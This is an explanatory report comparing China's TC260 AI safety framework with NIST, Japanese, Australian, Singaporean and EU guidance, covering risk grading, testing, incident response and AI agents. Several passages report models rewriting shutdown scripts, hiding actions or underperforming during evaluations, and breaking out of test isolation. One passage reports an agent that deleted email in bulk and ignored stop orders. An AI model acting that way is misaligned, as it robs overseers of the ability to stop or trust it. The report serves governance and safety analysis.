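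The ranking also became outdated quickly. Ten months later, in version 3.0, TC260 cited industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so they could continue a task. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT had already added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its main safety benchmark in February 2026, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

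### Models without a single use

A general-purpose model has no single scenario to score. The same language model can sort patients, mark essays and write software, and its developer may never learn about most of its uses. Dhiman notes that critics make a similar complaint about the EU's tiers, which depend on an intended purpose.

TC260's draft standard avoids the problem by grading applications. The company that turns the model into a triage assistant grades the assistant, and the company that turns it into a homework helper grades the helper. This approach is sensible but limited, because a flaw in the model will appear in both products and in thousands of others whose makers have each assessed only their own. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 already warned of defects in open-source base models spreading downstream.

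One way to fill the gap is to test the model itself. AI Safety in China describes how CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. When the evaluation simulated non-experts asking for attack code, the models produced working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm unmodified. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious ends, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

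Such a rating applies to the model wherever it is used, so it could supply part of the intelligence score for every product built on it. But it cannot replace the scenario, because a coding model that writes working malware is a greater worry on a public website than inside a bank that logs every request.

### Products that grow after release

Scale is the easiest dimension to measure for an established service but the hardest to know at release. AI Safety in China reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread through China so fast in early 2026 that three state bodies issued warnings about it within about two months. A grade based on its initial number of users would soon have been out of date.

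A provider can regrade a risk whenever use passes a set threshold. This works for a service whose accounts the provider can count, but not for an open-weight model, because the copies run on other people's machines. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, law scholars at Tongji University, find that China lacks adequate means of tracking how open models spread, according to the same newsletter's summary of their paper.

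One proposal sorts models into tiers by their capability and whether their distribution can be controlled. The lowest tier covers models with low capability or restricted distribution. The middle tier covers models that have both civilian and harmful uses but whose spread someone can still control. The highest covers capable models that would pose a serious threat in malicious hands. A developer can apply these tiers before release, when it has no users to count but can still decide whether to publish the weights. For open models, this looks like a better measure than scale.

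### Companies that grade themselves

The draft standard leaves the grading to developers and operators, who have fewer safeguards to pay for if the grade is lower. Outside checks are the usual remedy. Li Yangchun described self-assessment, third-party verification and official spot checks in 央广网, and also said that tests should follow real scenarios and change with the technology.

How well this works will depend partly on which scores an inspector can verify. An inspector can compare the claimed scenario with the company's advertising and contracts and ask for the number of accounts, but the intelligence score is more open to dispute.

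Averaging the three scores also gives companies more to gain from understating one than taking the maximum does. Suppose the triage company gets its scenario score lowered from 4 to 3 by arguing that nurses review every suggestion. The average drops from 3.7 to 3.3, and after rounding the product falls from major to considerable. Under the maximum rule the grade would not change, because the scale score still sets it, and user numbers are hard to disguise. A regulator that chose the average would therefore need to check all three scores.

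### Rare and extreme harms

Extreme harms are hard to grade with any method described so far. Multiplying NIST's two quantities, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills ten million people equals ten expected deaths a year. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the figure is 1,000 deaths. No such accident has happened, so past accidents can't show which estimate is right, yet the choice between them determines whether the risk ranks at the top of the list or near the bottom.

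TC260's dimensions don't require estimates of probability, but they can understate the risk of a model still in the laboratory, which has hardly any users and so scores 1 for scale. Some of the incidents that caused concern during the drafting of version 3.0 happened at that stage, when models under test broke out of isolation and reached real systems. If such a model scored 2 for scenario and 5 for intelligence, its average would be 2.7, below that of the homework helper.

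Many AI developers handle these harms separately, by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frameworks of companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. One company bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks for these capabilities. Another has four levels, from basic safeguards for minimal risk to maximum security measures. Neither approach requires counting users or estimating how often disasters occur.

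The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a comparable Chinese text outside TC260's system in July 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its recommendations. Before development begins, developers would use scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, to help predict the model's capabilities. They would then assess the model before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

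Thresholds seem to be the best available option for extreme harms, but they are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. TC260 reports in version 3.0 that some models lower their performance or conceal their actions when they detect an evaluation. A low score may therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that it recognised the test.

A threshold also achieves little unless someone has the power to act when a model crosses it. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers do not yet agree on whether China needs the comprehensive AI law that would have to come first.

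## What developers are asked to do before release

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework has four sets of guidelines. The first, section 5.1, covers model development.

### From parties to stages

In version 1.0, TC260 grouped its guidelines by audience, with ten for model developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors such as government, and six for general users. TC260 regrouped them by lifecycle stage in version 2.0 and kept that arrangement in 3.0. SESEC says the change was meant to leave fewer gaps and match how companies make AI products.

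TC260's framework now groups its advice by lifecycle stage, so further training counts as development whoever does it. Version 1.0 grouped it by role. A hospital that downloaded an open model and trained it further on its own patient notes would have looked under users in key sectors, where TC260 advised it to audit the system and limit access to data. The advice on checking a model for bias was in the developers' list, which a hospital had little reason to read. Grouping by stage also lets a company with several roles, such as Alibaba, give each list to the team that does the work.

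The drawback is that a stage may involve several companies. In version 1.0, TC260 told providers to review developers' "responsibility statements" so that they could trace responsibility back through every model underneath their product. TC260 still wants clear responsibilities for each party in version 3.0, but a start-up that pays one firm to label its data and another to fine-tune its model would have to divide the development tasks by contract. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "governance handoffs" for the points where responsibility or evidence passes to someone else, and identifies three, at the boundaries between the data, model, distribution and application layers.

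### The development tasks in order

TC260 uses "should" for all ten of the developers' tasks in version 1.0. It uses "encourage" for things it would merely welcome, such as companies sharing their best practices internationally. A developer that skips testing therefore departs from the guidance, while one that keeps its safety methods to itself only forgoes something TC260 encourages. The ten tasks are a useful baseline for each step, and the risks that TC260 lists in version 3.0 indicate where the work has grown.

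**Design.** Developers "should uphold a people-centered approach" and follow the ethics of science and technology. Nobody can test for a people-centred approach, but TC260 also named some ways to pursue it, including ethics reviews, expert evaluations and talks with the intended users, and an inspector can at least ask for minutes of these. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The committee is drawn from management and the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so it has no obvious outside members.

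**Data sourcing and labelling.** Developers should ensure that "data sources are clear and acquisition methods are compliant". In version 3.0, TC260 lists failure to keep training data records as part of a separate risk. It also warns that personal information can remain hidden in a model's parameters and leak later. In that case, deleting a patient's file from the dataset after training would not prevent the leak.

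Labelling means tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. TC260 blames labelling problems on incomplete rules, poorly qualified labellers and mistakes. If one labeller marks ambiguous scans as healthy and another marks them as suspect, the model may learn a pattern that neither intended. Batzolis and colleagues also warn of deliberate sabotage, since a labeller has access that an outside attacker lacks.

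**Training and alignment.** Alignment is the part of training that steers a model towards intended values and limits. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to "guarantee" the security of the training environment and to "come up with effective and reliable alignment algorithms". No computer network is fully secure, and developing such algorithms would take a research breakthrough. Version 3.0 is more realistic, acknowledging that an insufficiently aligned model may not properly grasp its safety rules.

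Batzolis and colleagues separate alignment from ordinary fine-tuning because attackers can corrupt them in different ways. A dishonest data curator can tamper with the example questions and answers used in fine-tuning. Alignment uses rankings to teach a model which answers people prefer, and a dishonest evaluator can corrupt those rankings, which a company would miss if it inspected only its text.

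**Components and computing.** Version 1.0 asked developers and others to track flaws in software and hardware and repair them promptly. Version 3.0 adds communication libraries, protocols and the skills that agents call to the list of things to track. One precaution is to sign the finished model cryptographically, so that a buyer can tell whether anyone has altered it. Batzolis and colleagues note that many developers still distribute models without such a check because there is no widely adopted standard. They also warn that a model can seem harmless at full precision and behave differently once someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. Developers should therefore test the version they plan to ship.

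TC260 says developers should "regularly conduct safety and security evaluation tests", but it does not specify what counts as a pass. Developers should first define the objectives and scope and assemble varied test data. They should then test the model using manual methods, automated methods or both, and try it in a sandbox.

Developers should write detailed test reports with plans for improvement, and tell providers and users what the product is for and what they must not do with it. They should also manage versions of the model and its datasets so that a commercial product can return to an earlier version.

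None of the ten tasks is to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. The closest is to evaluate a product's "readiness" against the legal and risk requirements of its target markets. A developer who found a serious fault could write an improvement plan, release the model anyway and still have completed all ten tasks.

### Sample sizes and pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, China's recommended national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, gives developers more exact targets. It took effect in November 2025, and TC260 developed it from a technical document of February 2024. Jia Kai, a scholar of public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described the earlier document as the first in which a national body set out the substance of an AI security assessment. He noted that it was not mandatory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, companies and outside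 testers used it. Regulators did use it when registering public chatbots, so its numerical targets carried more weight than its non-mandatory status suggests.

The 2024 document set these tests:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items chosen at random | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of all items | 98% acceptable |
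| The model answers risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| The model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused |
| The model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Developers also had to sample each source before collecting from it and exclude it if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. A second person had to approve every item labeled for safety.

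A model that refused every question would pass the first of the last two tests but fail the second, so a developer can't pass both by making the product useless. The questions cover 31 risks in five groups, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", then discrimination.

These thresholds catch only widespread problems. A dataset of a billion documents that just passed the human check at 96% might contain around 40 million unacceptable items. If an attacker had planted 250 pages with a false refund policy among the billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including even one. The software check would cover about 25 of them, but a filter that searches for banned words would not normally flag a refund policy. The tests were designed mainly to control content, so a developer worried about data poisoning needs other tests.

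Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for a requirement, 宜 ("should") for a recommendation and 可 ("may") for a permission. In a recommended standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it conforms, but the company can choose not to make that claim.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these tasks assume that a developer can correct a mistake after release, which is not true of copies of an open-weight model.

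TC260 has become warier of open models. Version 1.0 recommended open-sourcing AI technologies to strengthen the supply chain. Version 2.0 contains much more about governing open models, according to Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Version 3.0 goes further and sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use them. A state television presenter called these prohibitions "red lines" in an interview with Wen Yuheng, which 华侨网 also carried.

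Those prohibitions fall mainly on the person who downloads the model, which makes sense because the developer is not present when someone misuses a copy. But a voluntary framework gives the developer no power over that person, and a permissive licence gives very little. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence. That licence does not restrict how people use the software.

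The developer's own duties therefore have to come before release. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that shows one way to organise them. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company needs one approval to offer a model on its own servers and another to publish the weights. 程 describes three tiers for the second decision:

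- L1 models are assessed as less risky than the strongest comparable open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish them.
- L2 models match or exceed that model but fall short of a reference set of frontier models. DeepSeek may publish them only if they meet extra conditions.
- L3 is the top tier. DeepSeek may not publish these weights without a documented safety margin, meaning enough distance from its red lines.

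If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. Version 1.0's list of developer tasks lacked this stopping rule.

An evaluation a week earlier showed why the two approvals should be separate. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model, and Concordia found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Those guardrails run on the provider's side and are not released with the weights, so the higher figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to publish the weights.

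The lower two tiers are weak because they depend on what competitors do. If a rival published a riskier model, DeepSeek's L1 limit would rise even though its own model was no safer. DeepSeek could fairly reply that withholding a single model achieves little when people can download a riskier one. But if every developer reasons this way, the most careless company sets the limit for all of them.

Researchers and companies disagree about whether any such duties are enough. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues that nobody can contain an open-weight model after release, and that developers should release a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

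On the other side, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in favour of open weights. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, they argue that bad actors will get such models regardless, while others can use them for defence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel take a middle position in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They think technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open models safer.

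The defensive argument is strongest for capabilities that are already widespread and weaker for new ones, because attackers can use a new capability at once while hospitals and water companies may take months to repair their systems. Releasing a model in stages helps, since the developer can watch how people use the hosted version while it can still withdraw the model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in September 2026, and the weights were public by late October.

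Chinese officials have not yet set a general limit. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers that they did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He also points out that open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce its own tiers.

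Export law may impose some limits first. In October 2026, two ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code and restrictions on those that discover vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In a headline, Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

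### Testing in China, the United States and Japan

In the NIST AI RMF, most of a developer's work before release comes under the map and measure functions. To map a system, an organisation describes where people will use it, whom it could affect and what risks come with outside data and software. This gives it enough information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. To measure the system, it chooses metrics, runs tests in conditions like those of the intended use and records where the results may not hold. NIST words each item as a completed result, for example that test sets and metrics "are documented", and lets each organisation choose the items that suit it.

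Japan's AI Guidelines for Business have a separate chapter for developers, much as TC260's version 1.0 did. Developers should train on appropriate data, consider bias in the data and the model, build in security, keep records that allow later verification, and inform the businesses that will provide the system. Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on AI that Japan launched in 2023.

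The three texts treat testing as follows. The Chinese column uses the developers' list in version 1.0.

| | Chinese Framework | NIST AI RMF | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | "Regularly" | Before deployment and regularly in operation | During development; for advanced systems, also before and during deployment |
| What to test | Safety and security across varied scenarios, and tolerance of interference | Each relevant trustworthiness characteristic, in conditions like those of actual use | Performance in expected conditions and in unexpected ones |
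| Who tests | The developer | People other than the front-line developers, or independent assessors, take part | The developer; for advanced systems, outside testers too |
| Pass mark | None | The organisation's own risk tolerance | None |
| After a poor result | Write an improvement plan | Reduce the risk, or decide not to deploy | Reduce the risk |

NIST's version is the most useful to a company deciding whether to release a product, because it connects the test to that decision. Its weakness is that the company also chooses the standard it has to meet. The Chinese national standard has fixed numbers, so an inspector can compare two chatbots, but the numbers mostly measure whether the content is acceptable.

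Regulators also have less to inspect during development than later. Batzolis and colleagues sorted the provisions of the NIST AI RMF, the EU's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 into those that produce evidence and those that shape decisions. The evidence, such as logs and reports, is concentrated in distribution and use. The most consequential choices, about data, alignment and the limits of a model's abilities, come earlier, when regulators see least. This classification is the researchers' own and does not cover Chinese texts. But TC260 also gives development less space, with about two pages of guidelines on developing models in version 3.0 and nearly four on using applications.

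A developer that sells in all three countries could cover most of this with one test plan. The developer would need outside testers for its most advanced models, a written rule for when to cancel a release, and a separate bank of Chinese questions to check that its models meet the required refusal rates.

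## What is asked after release, and of whom

Once a developer releases a model, most of the remaining safety work falls to other organisations. In version 3.0, TC260 divides that work into building and deploying applications (section 5.2), operating and managing them (5.3), and accessing and using them (5.4).

None of the headings names a party, so a company has to work out from what it does which sections apply. For the hospital triage assistant, the software company that builds it would start with section 5.2, and whoever runs it day to day would start with 5.3. The hospital needs 5.4, and also 5.3 if it hosts the assistant on its own servers. Version 1.0 has a separate list for each audience, so it is still a useful guide to who is likely to do what.

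### Building and deploying an application

Access control starts with the builder, who decides what the application can reach. A triage assistant, for example, has to read a patient's answers and suggest a priority, but it does not need to open billing records or send email. TC260 lists excessive authorisation and badly configured components among the risks in version 3.0, and narrow permissions are the obvious precaution against both.

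The builder's tasks in version 2.0 also include checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, according to Geopolitechs. In version 1.0, TC260 asked providers to publish a product's abilities, limits, and intended users and uses, and to assess whether it could still provide a minimum level of service during a fault or an attack. For the triage assistant, that minimum might be sending every patient straight to a nurse.

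Human override also has to be designed into the software. TC260 told providers in version 1.0 to support the customer's supervision and control of the system in their service agreements, but an agreement is of little use if the software gives users no way to reject a suggestion.

### Running the application

After release, the operator's main job is to detect problems. In version 1.0, TC260 asked providers to monitor risks in real time and to report security incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. It also asked them to reserve a contractual right to correct or end a service if a customer misused it. Geopolitechs notes that version 2.0 called for both logs and watermarks at this stage.

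A useful log for the triage assistant would record the model version, the documents it consulted, its suggestion and the nurse's decision. If someone found a false entry in the document store, the hospital could use the log to trace the patients it affected. But the log would also be a large collection of health data that someone could steal. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre told state television that China needs more specific requirements and better technical tools where AI overlaps with data security and personal information, 央广网 reported.

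Updates can introduce faults too. When a developer changes a hosted model, a prompt that used to work may fail, so the provider should repeat its tests before it switches versions. Open-weight models don't update automatically, so the operator must find and install any fix itself.

Turning a system off may also be difficult. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that people may be unable to interrupt models that disable shutdown scripts. A sensible operator would therefore keep the shutdown mechanism out of the model's reach, for example by using a separate system to revoke its credentials. Agents make this monitoring harder.

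The NIST AI RMF is more concrete about withdrawal than version 3.0, which calls in general terms for safety until a product is retired. The RMF includes procedures for decommissioning systems safely, and its plans for post-deployment monitoring also cover appeals, override, incident response, recovery and change management. A hospital retiring its triage assistant, for example, would need to close the accounts, decide how long to keep the logs and have enough nurses on duty the next morning to triage patients without it.

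### Using the application

In version 1.0, TC260 set stricter duties for government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations whose work affects public safety or health than for ordinary users. All three groups should turn on multi-factor authentication, back up their data and keep AI under human authorisation. They should also not rely on it completely for decisions, and should be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident.

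TC260 asked such users to record the cases in which people reject an AI decision and to analyse the disagreements. If nurses reject 3% of the triage assistant's suggestions in March and 9% in April, just after an update, the hospital has a warning that the update may have caused a problem, and collecting this data takes almost no effort. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking its suggestions.

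Members of the public get simpler advice. Version 1.0 advised them to choose reputable products, read the terms, avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily and guard against excessive use by children. This suits someone choosing a chatbot, but a patient who arrives at a hospital with chest pain cannot choose which triage assistant the hospital uses.

### When something goes wrong

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published a practice guideline on emergency response, mainly for companies that provide AI services. AI Safety in China summarises its three types of incident:

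- content security, meaning harmful or illegal output, which includes sharing techniques for hacking or data theft;
- data security, such as leaks, tampering and data poisoning;
- cyberattacks, such as altering a model or overloading a service until it fails.

The company then grades the incident at one of four levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. These levels are separate from the five risk levels, which measure what might happen.

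| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

Suppose an attacker steals a password and edits the medical guidance that the triage assistant consults, so that the assistant ranks chest pain as a minor complaint. This is a data security incident, and the response has four phases.

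1. **Preparation.** Before any attack, the provider sets up a response team, writes plans and rules for escalation, holds drills and keeps a library of test questions up to date.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Software watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic. It raises an alert when the share of chest-pain patients marked urgent suddenly collapses.
3. **Response.** The team classifies the incident, activates the plan, contains the damage and reports to regulators. Suspending the service and retraining the model are two of the containment measures. Here retraining would be useless, because the attacker never touched the weights, and the team should restore a clean copy of the guidance instead.
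4. **Review.** The company audits what happened, shares the lessons and revises its plans, manuals and training.

The guideline is voluntary, but since November 2025 separate CAC rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. AI Safety in China finds that the guideline closely follows China's existing standards for such incidents.

Because the types are inherited, some harms have no obvious place among them. If the assistant misjudges a stroke with no attacker involved, the closest type is content security, since the national standard on generative AI lists inaccurate answers in services such as medical information as a content risk. A model that breaks out of a test environment fits even less well. The newsletter found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guideline but nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. TC260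 has since described such break-outs in version 3.0, so the guideline now looks due for revision.

### How responsibility passes along the chain

The triage assistant probably involves at least three organisations: a developer that trains a general language model, a provider that fine-tunes it on old triage records and sells the result, and a hospital that uses it in its waiting rooms. A bank that buys a fine-tuned model to screen loan applications is in much the same position as the hospital.

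Under version 1.0, documents were meant to connect the developer, the provider and the hospital. The provider reviewed the developer's responsibility statement, then passed its own account of the product's limits to the hospital. The hospital had to audit and supervise the system in its own setting.

Suppose the assistant underrates strokes in elderly patients. The base model may have too little information about strokes, the provider's records may include too few elderly patients, or the hospital may have removed the nurse's review to save time. Each organisation has evidence only about its own part, so an investigator may be unable to tell these causes apart unless all three have kept records.

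Courts have started to deal with similar questions. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes in September 2026, which sets out how to divide fault among drivers, vehicle makers and AI system providers after an autonomous driving accident. The opinion helps decide who pays for an accident but does less to settle who should have monitored the system beforehand.

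### Japan's matrix of duties

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business start with ten principles for every business. A table then shows what each principle adds for developers, providers and business users. The main rows, in abridged form, are these:

| Principle | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Use appropriate training data and anticipate how people will use the model | Reduce foreseeable harm and periodically check that customers use the service properly | Stay within the uses the provider planned for |
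| Fairness | Check data and models for bias | Check the whole system and its data for bias | Watch for bias in inputs and prompts |
| Privacy | Protect personal data in training | Build privacy protection into the service | Avoid entering personal data inappropriately |
| Security | Build in protection and follow new attacks | Protect the service and deal with vulnerabilities | Follow security measures |
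| Transparency | Keep records that allow verification | Document the system's design and inform customers | Inform the people affected |
| Accountability | Document development and explain it to providers | Write terms of service and explain the system to business users | Use the provider's documents and follow its terms |

A hospital manager can read one column to get a list of jobs, but the rows are more informative because they show what each party needs from the one before. For example, the hospital can stay within the planned uses only if the provider has described them.

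The matrix shows who does what more clearly than TC260's stages do, and it gives the provider a continuing duty to check how customers use the service. In practice, the roles in its columns can overlap. A provider that fine-tunes a model is also training one, so it should read the developer's column too, but it cannot document training that another company did. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has published a checklist for AI contracts, which the parties can use to settle such matters.

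### Australia's guidance for adopters

Australia's National AI Centre starts from the other end of the chain, with an organisation that may have bought all its AI from someone else. Its Guidance for AI Adoption has six practices:

1. decide who is accountable;
2. understand impacts and plan accordingly;
3. measure and manage risks;
4. share essential information;
5. test and monitor;
6. maintain human control.

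There is a short version for organisations new to AI and a longer one for governance and technical staff. The centre also supplies a tool for screening proposed uses and templates for an AI policy and a register of each system the organisation uses.

A small clinic could take these steps right away by putting one person in charge of its triage assistant, listing the assistant in the register, asking the supplier for evidence of testing, and keeping a paper procedure for when the software fails. The steps largely overlap with TC260's advice to key-sector users, but focus more on management and less on passwords and encryption.

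The guidance cannot force a supplier to answer a customer's questions. A state health department buying for a hundred hospitals can refuse to sign until it sees the test results, while a clinic with four doctors will probably have to accept the standard terms. The National AI Centre's approach therefore works best for large customers, even though small ones need it more.

### Missing information

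All of these approaches depend on information that the developer has and others lack. In version 3.0, TC260 notes that the safeguards of closed models are hard to audit and may not distinguish well between settings. Blocking questions about overdoses might make sense on a public website but be dangerous in an emergency department. The hospital may learn about the block only when the assistant refuses to answer.

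Every framework proposes some form of disclosure. TC260 used responsibility statements in version 1.0, and Japan relies on the documents in its matrix. NIST includes policies for risks from third-party software and data, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI compares its proposed disclosure to a food label, with standard headings for data, testing and known limits.

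The food-style label seems the most promising because a buyer could compare two products without being an expert. But the label describes the model as the developer released it. After fine-tuning, the provider has to write a new label and may not know which of the original results still hold.

### When modification makes a new developer

Even a little fine-tuning can undo a developer's safety work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents, and it then complied with many requests it had refused before. Harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, though less. A provider that fine-tunes a model on triage records therefore has good reason to repeat the developer's safety tests.

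Under TC260's arrangement by stage, section 5.1 already applies to such a provider, but the framework does not specify how much of the original model the new developer is responsible for.

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company would be responsible only for its modification. This threshold is easy to apply, but fine-tuning on Qi's ten examples would fall far below it. A rule based on what a modification changes would be better for safety than one based on compute, although it would require testing after every change.

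Singapore borrows another approach from cloud computing, where the cloud company secures its data centres and the customer looks after its own passwords. Singapore's generative AI framework suggests that companies allocate responsibility in advance according to how much control each has. The provider would then answer for its fine-tuning data, and the hospital for the decision to drop a nurse's review. This approach is less helpful when a fault arises only from the combination of the two.

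### Harm across many deployments

Some faults are too rare for any one customer to recognise. Suppose the triage assistant makes a particular dangerous mistake about once a year in each of 500 hospitals. Each hospital might reasonably attribute its one case to bad luck, even though the mistake happens more than once a day across all of them.

The provider could spot the pattern if all 500 hospitals were its customers and reported their mistakes. If the fault comes from an open-weight model that ten providers have adapted, each provider sees only a fraction of the cases, and the model's developer may see none. A regulator would receive a report only if a single incident was serious enough, and no party clearly has the duty to add the cases up.

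The frameworks offer partial remedies. NIST's framework includes telling affected communities and other relevant parties about incidents and errors, and Singapore's proposes reporting channels for generative AI. According to 央广网, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies could pass incident notices and other shareable knowledge to customers and security companies. Tang also suggested collecting governance cases for customers to consult, and bringing customers and security companies together to write standards.

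Industry bodies know the products, but their members may not want to disclose their failures. The CAC is better placed to keep a national record because it already receives reports of serious cybersecurity incidents. It would need to accept reports of minor incidents too, since misjudging a single patient would probably count as a level 4 incident or not count as an incident. These reports would need to include the name and version of the base model.

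### The regulatory sandbox

In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 devotes section 4.3 to regulatory sandboxes, calling in the heading for a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" mechanism. These are supervised trials agreed with officials, not the isolated computer environments that engineers call sandboxes.

The opening principles limit tolerance for error by calling for authorities to act promptly on dangers to the public's legal rights, the public interest, national security or human survival.

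Officials might agree to a six-month trial of a triage assistant in three hospitals, with a nurse reviewing every suggestion and an automatic stop after a set number of serious errors. The provider would learn how the product performs with real patients, and the regulator would see evidence before writing a rule.

Version 3.0 offers room for error, but because it is voluntary, a company can already depart from it without breaking the law or asking permission. The company needs protection from binding rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, which TC260 cannot grant. The value of a Chinese sandbox will depend on what the CAC or a sector ministry agrees to tolerate, and on who compensates a patient hurt during the trial.

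Singapore's AI assurance sandbox concentrates on testing. *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026) describes projects in which developers, testers and governance specialists evaluated systems in real deployments, including some involving healthcare, minors and recruitment. Galvez sees a wider shift in governance from abstract model risks to how autonomous systems behave in use. Such tests can catch the stroke problem in a particular hospital, but they are expensive to repeat in hundreds of others, so the results should accompany the product.

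### Who checks the work

Most of the duties after release depend on companies doing what they say they do. In remarks carried by 央广网, Li Yangchun described a remedy that combines self-assessment, third-party verification and official spot checks. Li also called for testing throughout a product's life, with assessments at set stages and emergency tests when needed.

Self-assessment is cheap and draws on people who know the system, but the provider is tempted to rate itself generously. A third party can repeat the tests, though a tester chosen and paid by the provider has a reason to be lenient. Of the three, a spot check is the only one in which the provider controls neither the questions nor the inspector.

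Spot checks also have to be frequent enough to catch false self-assessments. If inspectors chose 5% of products at random each year, a product with a false self-assessment would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a check. Inspectors would do better to check high-grade products more often, follow up complaints, and pick some low-grade products at random so that companies gain less from grading their products too low.

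The inspectors could also start with records instead of new tests, because China still lacks routine professional tests for several important risks. An inspector visiting the hospital can ask for last month's rejected suggestions, the date of the last drill and the name of the person who can switch the assistant off.

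## How the frameworks were extended to AI agents

A safety scheme built for chatbots focuses on outputs, because a person can ignore a bad answer. An AI agent acts on its own answers, so harm can also come from its permissions, tools, memory and sequence of steps.

In February 2026 a company executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task the agent compressed its working context, lost the instruction, and began deleting messages in bulk. Repeated orders to stop had no immediate effect, and the executive had to turn off the computer. Fu Shan of CAICT traces the problem to identity, because software that can't tell a user's actions from those of the user's agent can't easily set separate limits for the agent or undo what it did.

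A content filter would not have helped, since nothing the agent wrote was false or illegal. Tests of single answers also don't measure how small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 60% of the time.

### The four agent risks in version 3.0

TC260 lists four agent risks in version 3.0. Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card to buy office supplies. The agent reads staff requests, compares suppliers, places orders and pays.

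Identity and permission risks include stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive access. For example, a purchasing agent needs to read the list of approved suppliers. If it can also edit the list, anyone who gains control of the agent can add a fake supplier and use the agent to pay it.

Reasoning and planning risks arise when an agent misunderstands its user's intention, strays from a sensible path or has its goal hijacked. TC260 attributes them to design limits, changes in the environment and outside interference. An agent told to get the printer working by Monday might buy a new printer when the old one only needed toner.

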